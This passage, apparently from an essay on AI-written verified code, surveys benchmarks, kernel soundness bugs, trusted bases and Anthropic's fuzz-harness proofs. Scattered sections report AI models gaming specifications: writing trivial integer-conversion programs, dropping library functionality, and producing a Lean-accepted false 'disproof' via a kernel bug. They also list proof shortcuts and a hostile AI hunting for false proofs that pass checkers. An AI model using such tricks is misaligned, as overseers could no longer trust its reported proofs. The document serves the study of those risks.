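It could also choose a program that is easier to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reproduces an attempt at a similar task by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The program converts both lists to ordinary integers, adds them, and converts the sum back into digits. The specification allows this, although it defeats the purpose of writing an addition routine.

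### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications from existing verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. They used language models to translate many of the tasks between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They then removed files that failed to compile or had other defects, which left 10,868 tasks for the experiments. Nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten on the hard set about arithmetic with very large numbers.

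| Language | Tasks that at least one of nine models solved | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The 82% that Tegmark quoted in his talk is the Dafny figure pooled across nine models, which gives each task up to 45 attempts instead of five. A developer could likewise run nine models and keep any answer that the verifier accepts, but no single model reached 82%. The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of those tasks.

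Several things probably explain the gap between languages. Dafny's solver does much of the proving, and its integers have no size limit. Verus programs use machine integers, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself, and most of its training in the language came from mathematics rather than software. The models in this experiment also saw the proof state only after each complete attempt, rather than after every step.

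Bursuc and colleagues examined five randomly chosen successes from each source in each language to check whether the specifications were the intended ones. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and translation had distorted the specifications of another 15%. Roughly a quarter of the sampled successes therefore solved a different problem from the original. Cutting every figure by a quarter would be wrong, because the sample gave small sources as much weight as large ones and the problems varied between languages.

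### The same tasks with a better loop

The low Lean scores depended heavily on the loop. In May 2026, Yao, whose thesis Tegmark supervised at MIT, returned to 423 of the Lean tasks. These came from the three sources with the most reliable specifications, and 189 of them were from VERINA, a benchmark that originally also asked models to write the specification.

Yao first repeated the five-attempt loop using newer models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation, including its failed attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

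| Source of the Lean tasks | Five attempts, no reasoning | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| Large-number arithmetic | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| All 423 tasks | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

More frequent checking cannot explain the first jump, because GPT-5.4 submitted an average of 3.5 solutions per task in ten calls, fewer than the five the old loop allowed. It used the other calls to search the library. Running all 423 tasks with ten calls each cost about $65 at list prices, or 15 cents a task, on favourable assumptions about how the provider bills repeated text.

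The harder tasks took many calls. On large-number arithmetic, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of 62 tasks after twenty calls and 42 after thirty. Yao suggests that the model tends to stick to its first strategy and succeeds only after abandoning it. To encourage variety, Yao built a coordinating agent that sent out helpers with different strategies, but the first version solved only 67.8% of the tasks within fifty calls. A later design used less text and did better on tasks of medium difficulty, but the plain agent still did better on the hardest ones.

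Even with a good loop, results depend on the model. With the same fifty calls, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 24.6%. Yao's 95% also covers less than a tenth of the benchmark's usable Lean tasks, chosen partly for their quality, so it can't simply replace the 27%. It does show that models can now write short verified programs in Lean.

### CLEVER and its faulty specifications

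*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests an even longer chain of work on 161 short programming exercises. For each exercise, the model first turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed the whole chain for one of the 161 exercises.

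In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the exercises to three agents in May 2026: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open model Kimi K2.5. The best result under CLEVER's own rules rose to 59 of 161. The agents also had more time and better tools than the 2025 systems, so the models account for only part of the gain.

Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the specification "the list is non-empty and the result is its first element" requires every possible input to be non-empty, which no program can guarantee. Two exercises depended on open mathematical conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence.

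Each model had one run per exercise. On the 78 exercises without such defects, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved 72 programs (92.3%), Claude 70 and Kimi 53. These figures measure both synthesis and proof, but only for single short functions.

GPT-5.4 completed 105 proofs against CLEVER's references, but 33 of them certified programs against statements that the benchmark's creators now accept were wrong.

When the agents worked from specifications they wrote themselves, Claude completed 151 of 157 feasible exercises (96.2%). This result is less firm, because a specification counted as valid if the agent judged it a defensible reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

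### Proofs about programs that already exist

Some of the most impressive results involve no program synthesis. In DafnyBench, a model has to restore the hints that the verifier needs, such as loop invariants, to 782 Dafny programs from which they were removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore treats it as a test of local proof repair. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, and Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% when they pooled the results of several models.

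A much harder test uses Iris, a framework in Coq for proving that programs are correct when several threads share memory. A single non-trivial lemma, an intermediate result used in larger proofs, can take an expert hours or days to prove, because the proof must cover every order in which the threads might act. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris but kept the lemmas' statements. Their system, Aria, used Claude Opus 4.7 to attempt a new proof of each lemma, with up to 30 retries.

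Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas, and nobody intervened after the run started. It proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and no lemma needed more than 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma, although the hardest one took 4.7 hours.

The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut off access to the internet and to older versions of the files, and they report that the new proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed. Aria proved all of them, 90.3% at the first attempt. These results are good evidence against simple copying, though the model could still have drawn on related proofs in Coq.

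Aria wrote no programs, and human experts had already done another difficult job, choosing lemmas that break a long argument into manageable steps. Smaller steps made the work easier. The Lean translation has 72 lemmas and the Coq original has 49, and Aria's first-attempt success rate was lower on the Coq version, at 75.5%.

Newer agents do similarly well on other proof-only tests. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reported that agents without specialised tools proved between 93 and 100 of the 100 tasks tested from VeriSoftBench, a collection of 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects. The surrounding software mattered here too. With the specialised tools added, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in the coding agent Codex, but only 67 to 70 in another, OpenCode.

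### Longer programs

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark have solutions of under 100 lines. Even among these, Bursuc and colleagues found that success fell as the solutions grew longer. The length of the specification predicted success much less well, since a short statement can be very hard to prove and a long one may consist mostly of definitions that add little difficulty. The models produced code easily but struggled with the proofs.

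In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could write and verify more than single functions. They built 43 Lean projects from real software, including blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures, with a total of 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent had 90 minutes per project and succeeded only if it proved every specification.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, and its failures clustered in a few projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, often because all of them depended on the same missing invariant. If the failures had fallen at random, GPT-5.5 would have completed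 hardly any projects with 63 specifications, the average number.

Length is therefore only part of the difficulty, and the number of lemmas that must build on one another is a more telling measure. Ye and colleagues took the proofs from projects that GPT-5.5 had completed and looked at how the other runs handled the same specifications. When the agents wrote both code and proof, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no supporting lemma, but only 50.6% of those needing a chain of four or more. Aria avoided much of this work by using human-made lemmas.

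Proof also took most of the effort. GPT-5.5 typically settled on about 65 lines of code within half an hour, then kept extending its proofs, which reached 1,077 lines. Completed projects had about twice as much proof as unfinished ones, with a similar amount of code.

Letting agents write the program as well as the proof helped in some cases and hurt in others. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. In 17 other cases, an agent completed a project when the code was fixed but failed when it also had to write the code. The agents seldom simplified a program after its proof got stuck, although being able to do so is one of the main advantages of producing the two together.

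### Repairs to real software

In all of these tests except CLEVER, the model starts from a finished formal specification, but a programmer fixing code usually starts from a bug report in plain English. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) uses 500 such reports about widely used Python projects. The fixes are small, changing two functions and 14 lines on average, but they have to fit into large existing codebases.

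One complaint is that the plotting library Matplotlib sometimes cut off the top of a histogram. The formal specification requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side. The repaired code calls older functions. Proving all of them correct would be impractical, so the benchmark describes them with axioms, which are statements the proof assumes. Ma, Mikek and their co-authors tested the axioms by running the older functions on many inputs.

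In SWE-Proof, the verifier can't check the Python repair directly inside the project it belongs to. The agent therefore writes a version of the repair in a language that the verifier accepts and proves that version correct. A panel of language models then judges whether the Python code does the same thing. SWE-Proof tests synthesis as well as proof, but it relies on the panel's judgment to connect the proof to the code that people will run.

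Without any formal methods, Claude Opus 4.8 produced repairs that passed the project's hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. An auditor, also a language model, then looked for inputs on which these repairs behaved differently from the official ones. Repairs in only 58.2% of cases also passed this check, so nearly a third of those that had passed every test were apparently still wrong.

Next, Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct formal specification. Across three verifiers, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose to about 95%, and almost all of those had a valid proof. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. Telling the agent only where to make the repair raised the pass rate to 88.2%, so the specification added about seven percentage points beyond that.

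When the agent had to write its own specification, the benefit disappeared. Its best score was 85.6%, about the same as without verification, even though it usually proved its code correct. In a separate test of specification writing, only about 56% of the agent's specifications passed an audit. Most of the others were accurate but covered only part of the required behaviour, so a program could satisfy them without fixing the fault.

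## What must be trusted besides the proof

Tegmark's favourite proof checker, a 300-line Python program for Metamath, can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms. But people who run a verified program care about what the machine will do, which depends on much more than the checker. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean.

Most vericoding experiments also use tools with a larger trusted base than Metamath's. A Dafny result, for example, depends on the SMT solver and on Dafny's translation of the program into a solver query.

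### From the running machine back to the checker

Unverified code usually surrounds the verified part. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent ran the library about 105 million times on inputs generated to make it fail. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but nobody had proved anything about the code that reads ZIP file headers. A 156-byte file whose header falsely gave the size of its contents as several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash.

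The hardware model is a formal description of what the processor does. CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that its output behaves like the source program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang and colleagues, 2011) reported that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction, so the compiler sometimes produced instructions that the chip doesn't have. The assembler, an unverified tool that processes the compiler's output, happened to reject them.

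Most verified programs go through an ordinary compiler, which can break properties that the proof doesn't cover. For example, cryptographers write code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret key, so that attackers can't learn the key by measuring time. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that a compiler may optimize such code into code that branches on the secret. The program would still give correct answers, but its timing would reveal the key. The runtime, the support code that ships with a language, can also fail. When a program requests n bytes from Lean's runtime, the runtime reserves n + 24. In the attack on lean-zip, n was 2^64 − 1, so the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far past the end of a 23-byte space. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

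The formal semantics defines what each construct of the programming language means. The tool hax supplies one for Rust by translating Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, wrote examples of valid Rust that hax translated without a warning and that passed functional tests, even though the translation differed from the Rust code in a way that broke security. A proof about the translation would have been correct but would not have been reliable evidence about the Rust program.

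A proof may also rest on axioms added for convenience, as in SWE-Proof when a repair calls older functions. If an added axiom is false, the proof may establish nothing. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found an incorrect specification of multiplication in a cryptographic library, and the proofs that relied on it as an axiom were therefore unsound.

The last item is the checker itself.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

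The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add one if it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with the help of AI, which Lean accepted. The proof was wrong, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why Lean accepted it.

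Lean lets users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for instance, might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. To handle a type nested inside another like this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from "False", so the bug made every statement provable.

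Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the malformed expression. But a Lean file may contain small programs that run while Lean processes it and can send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also tamper with the compiled files or with memory, and the kernel has to withstand bad input by itself.

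On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. An hour later, the Lean team posted a fix that makes the kernel check the arguments it had skipped. It was the second such fix within a week. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found an earlier kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, but the Collatz bug did, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

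Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the neglected arguments, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug and wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A second checker adds little protection where it copies the first, and a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

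### What more checkers add

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that the extra checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, since nanoda would have stopped attacks that used these mistakes, but they were found by deliberately looking for bugs, and nobody had submitted a false theorem that relied on them.

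Paulson proposes putting less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, whereas Isabelle and related systems construct such types from a few basic axioms, a task Paulson compares to breaking rocks. An error in that construction may stop a proof from working, but it can't produce a false theorem. Paulson's argument favours a tiny checker like Metamath's, though a developer who adopted one would give up much of the tooling behind the recent results in Lean.

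Lean's developers have chosen to verify the checkers instead. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "False" if set theory is consistent. It can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the extra assurance takes little time.

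This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To be accepted, a false theorem would then have to pass two programs built with different compilers. One Lean command now runs four checkers in addition to the official one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people turned to con-leche to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

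Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, and he considers the risk theoretical. But Lean does have bugs, and AI has made them much easier to find.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

A proof checked by a perfect kernel may still prove a different theorem from the one promised. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project's blog for mathematicians who use Lean, proposes four questions to ask before believing a claim that a theorem has been proved in Lean.

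1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first can be surprisingly hard. The blog gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot that quickly. The statement of a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. In a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.)

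Compiling a large proof can require a powerful machine. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question is whether the proof takes shortcuts. The simplest is "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. Lean then also accepts anything proved from that statement. A prover can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or use a command that runs compiled code to settle a question. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, using that command adds the compiler to the trusted base. A subtler trick is to keep the theorem's wording but change the definition of a word in it.

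*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, demonstrates these tricks with seven small Lean files that all build successfully. One uses no tricks, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime. Asking Lean to list the axioms exposes two of the six false results, and running the kernel again exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel's check. The other three alter definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including nanoda's, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

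Software can block most of these tricks if it has a trusted copy of the goal. Rute (2025) asked on Lean's forum for a tool to confirm that the proved statement matches a reference statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Comparator now does this, and Bursuc and colleagues' script did something similar in their experiments. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends such precautions for any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed, and groups these proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive.

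The obvious test for the fourth question is to run other kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website written by AI agents applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. An update had also changed which library proof Lean picked, so eight theorems now depended on an axiom that, according to their pages, they avoided. After repairs, six kernel runs accepted all 26 files. However, no kernel could have detected that 13 descriptions on the site had claimed more than the files proved.

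### libcrux

The cryptographic library libcrux is an example of deployed software with these gaps. Its project page describes it as "a formally verified cryptographic library", and the messaging app Signal uses part of it.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, chief research scientist at Cryspen, has described what the proofs cover in the company's libcrux library. Some of the code comes from HACL*, an older library that has been proved to use memory safely and compute the right functions. For the newer algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which should resist quantum computers, Cryspen had proved many of the core modules correct and free of runtime errors. The Rust code wrapped around HACL* and the low-level functions that call special processor instructions were unverified.

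In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two kinds of computer. One kind lacked a processor instruction, and the unverified routine used in its place passed on the wrong arguments. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reported five more defects in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. In one, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but its wrapper crashed the program instead of passing the error on.

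Another bug was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. It numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption method must never use the same number twice, because an attacker who sees a repeat may be able to read messages. The code checked for overflow, but it compared the counter with a value too large for 32 bits to hold. Symbolic Software says that verification isn't designed to catch bugs like these five. That seems wrong for the counter, since Verus rejects arithmetic that might overflow, but nobody had applied such a tool to that code.

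Bhargavan replied on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The clearest was a rounding error. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before dividing and drops the remainder. One function in the specification divided by 2^d, so it should have added 2^(d−1). It instead added 1,664, the correct value for the function above it, which divided by 3,329. With d = 1 and an input of 0, the specification gave 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

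The Rust code had the right formula, so a proof that it met the specification should have failed and revealed the mistake in the specification. But the build was set to accept the relevant module without checking its proof. Another module contained a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit, and the build skipped that proof by default because it was slow. The documentation listed both modules as fully verified. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code had to pass verification again, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting that ever turned the slow proofs on.

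The rounding error would matter more in verified synthesis. In libcrux, people wrote the code separately from the specification, so a completed check would have compared correct code with a wrong specification. A synthesiser starts from the specification, so given this one, it would probably write a program that returned 832, and the proof would succeed.

By June 2026 Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, had counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, one of which caused decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. A four-way comparison that bshastry reports in *cross checking post quantum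 kem part 2* provides some evidence in libcrux's favour, as it ran libcrux's ML-KEM code about 10 million times and found no disagreement.

### Whether scrutiny can be concentrated

Defenders of verification reply that the trusted base is small, shared by many projects, and open for anyone to inspect, so reviewers know where to look. Studies of other verified systems mostly support this.

Yang and his colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found errors in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. After about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no wrong output code.

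In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which must keep data consistent across several computers even when some fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols, and most were where verified code met unverified code. The team then built a tool to test those boundaries, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

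HACL* has a similar history. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and add 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1% of the total. According to Bhargavan, in nine years they twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

These results show that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover. The claim that projects share the trusted base is only partly true. Every Lean project uses the same kernel and runtime, so a bug in either exposes them all until a single repair fixes it for everyone. But wrappers and specifications are new in each project, and all 13 of Kobeissi's vulnerabilities were in code written for the libraries themselves. Reviewers would have to check new wrappers and specifications for every program a synthesiser produced.

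Openness also helps an attacker. The hostile AI that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind could run its own copies of the public checkers and keep trying until one false proof passed them all. Verified kernels make that much harder, but they don't protect against attacks on the compiler, the wrapper or the specification.

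## Verifying real software and what it costs

People were using synthesised programs years before language models could write programs. Two of the best-known examples are a spreadsheet feature and a generator of cryptographic code, and only the generator's programs come with proofs.

### Synthesised code in everyday use

Excel has had a feature called Flash Fill since 2013. When a user types "Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace" in a column of full names, Excel searches a small language of text operations for a program that fits the example, then runs it on the other rows. As with any synthesis from examples, the correct output for those rows is never specified, so there is nothing to prove the program against. "Take the first word" and "drop the last word" both turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Ada", but the first turns "Mary Ann Evans" into "Mary" and the second turns it into "Mary Ann". The user has to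 check the column and correct any mistakes. That is good enough for a spreadsheet, where the programs are short and a wrong answer is usually easy to see and undo.

Fiat Cryptography, a project from MIT, generates code with proofs. Much of modern cryptography multiplies large numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, such as 2^255 − 19. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the code has to split each number into pieces, multiply the pieces and recombine them. Because 2^255 leaves a remainder of 19, the code can avoid a slow division by multiplying the part of the result above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and adding it to the rest. The same method works with the small prime 29, which is 2^5 − 3. Since 100 = 3 × 32 + 4, and 32 leaves a remainder of 3, the remainder of 100 is 3 × 3 + 4 = 13.

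Programmers used to write this code by hand for each prime and each type of processor. A forgotten carry might affect so few inputs that no test would find it. Fiat Cryptography instead generates the code by specialising a general method, proved correct in Rocq, to the prime the user chooses. Google put some of the generated code into BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in its Chrome browser.

Arithmetic suited the method because the specification is a single equation that mathematicians settled long ago, and because cryptographers need many variants of the same routine, so one proof can be reused many times. Most software has neither advantage, and anyone who wanted a proof about an operating system, for instance, had to write it by hand.

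### The price of seL4

The standard example of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the program that controls every other program's access to the processor and memory. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, follows a formal specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at roughly two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. Drawing on the team's own retrospective, the cryptography engineer Adam Langley reports in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation, even though the project was large enough for them to become very experienced.

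Changing verified code requires further proof work. After completing the first proof, the seL4 team added a new kind of permission for replying to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Small local changes took much less work. The team came to treat "proof engineering" as a distinct skill, which meant structuring proofs so that code changes would disturb as little of them as possible.

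Few companies could afford to verify a large program at the rate past projects achieved. The formal methods company Theorem calculates in *lf-lean* that the C compiler CompCert, seL4 and other landmark projects produced a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate a million-line program would take some 390 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the program's length.

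### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took its specifications from existing tests rather than writing new ones.

Fuzzing is a way of looking for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies at least one fuzz harness, a short program that receives a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

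1. Compile the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, include extra checks that turn a silent memory error into a crash.
2. Combine the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux. Software then generates the statement to be proved, which is essentially that the harness never fails.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
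4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new statement for the repaired program, and Claude tries again.

The resulting theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check, however the modelled operating system responds. Fuzzing could never try that many inputs. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library, for example, might compress the input, decompress it, and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that the library recovers every input in that range exactly.

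Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points (harnesses) across the 123 libraries. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes one of them, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A fuzzer rarely reaches such bugs because it mostly tries small inputs, which run faster. A proof has to cover large inputs too, because the theorem includes them.

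The easiest library to prove safe is one that does nothing, so Claude could have made its proofs easier by removing functionality from the libraries it was allowed to change. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged every change for audit.

The theorems describe single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget on a modelled RISC-V machine, whereas most servers and personal computers have x86 or ARM processors. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but the restriction to RISC-V may not last. On 30 October, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, and believed it to be the first such proof published.

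### How much proof is a lot of proof

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the project's total in its title. OpenNET reports that a typical program had about 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines per line of C. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so the difference per line of C is even larger than these ratios suggest.

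The seL4 theorem covers everything the kernel does, while most of Claude's theorems establish only that a program doesn't crash. The extra length of Claude's proofs therefore doesn't mean that its theorems were harder or that it proved more. Much of the extra length has other causes. A proof about machine code has to track registers and memory addresses that a proof about C can mostly leave out. It must also cover the harness, the inserted checks, and any standard C library code, since these are all part of the compiled program. The seL4 engineers had a strong reason to keep their proof short, because they had to write and maintain it themselves. Nobody needs to read Claude's proofs, so their length matters only for the cost of generating and checking them.

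Person-hours are a better measure of verification effort than lines of proof, because proof length is now a poor indicator of how much work people did. Measured in person-hours, the effort has changed enormously since seL4.

### A correct proof about a library with a bug

A proof about a harness covers only the one way that harness calls the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data in chunks. When a program asks for more bytes, the library should limit the request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits it to the total length of the data.

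Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read should stop after the remaining 24 bytes, but it returns 40, including 16 from memory past the end of the data. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total, so the mistake has no effect. Claude could correctly prove that this harness never crashes, but any ordinary program that reads in chunks could still trigger the bug.

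Lim and colleagues propose a more general kind of harness. It treats the input bytes as a list of library calls, in any order and with any permitted arguments, and leaves out calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from data already closed. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. The proofs should be considerably harder, because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between them.

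### From "does not crash" to "does the right thing"

Most of the Anthropic project involved no program synthesis, because the code already existed and Claude changed it only to remove bugs. The property was also much weaker than anyone would want for new code. A synthesiser given only the requirement that a parser never crash could return one that ignores its input and produces nothing.

Two smaller parts of the project went further. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. The code was again old, but the theorem concerned what it should do. Claude also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and the project checked it with Verus. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is much more substantial than the short functions in vericoding benchmarks. This part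 of the project comes closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

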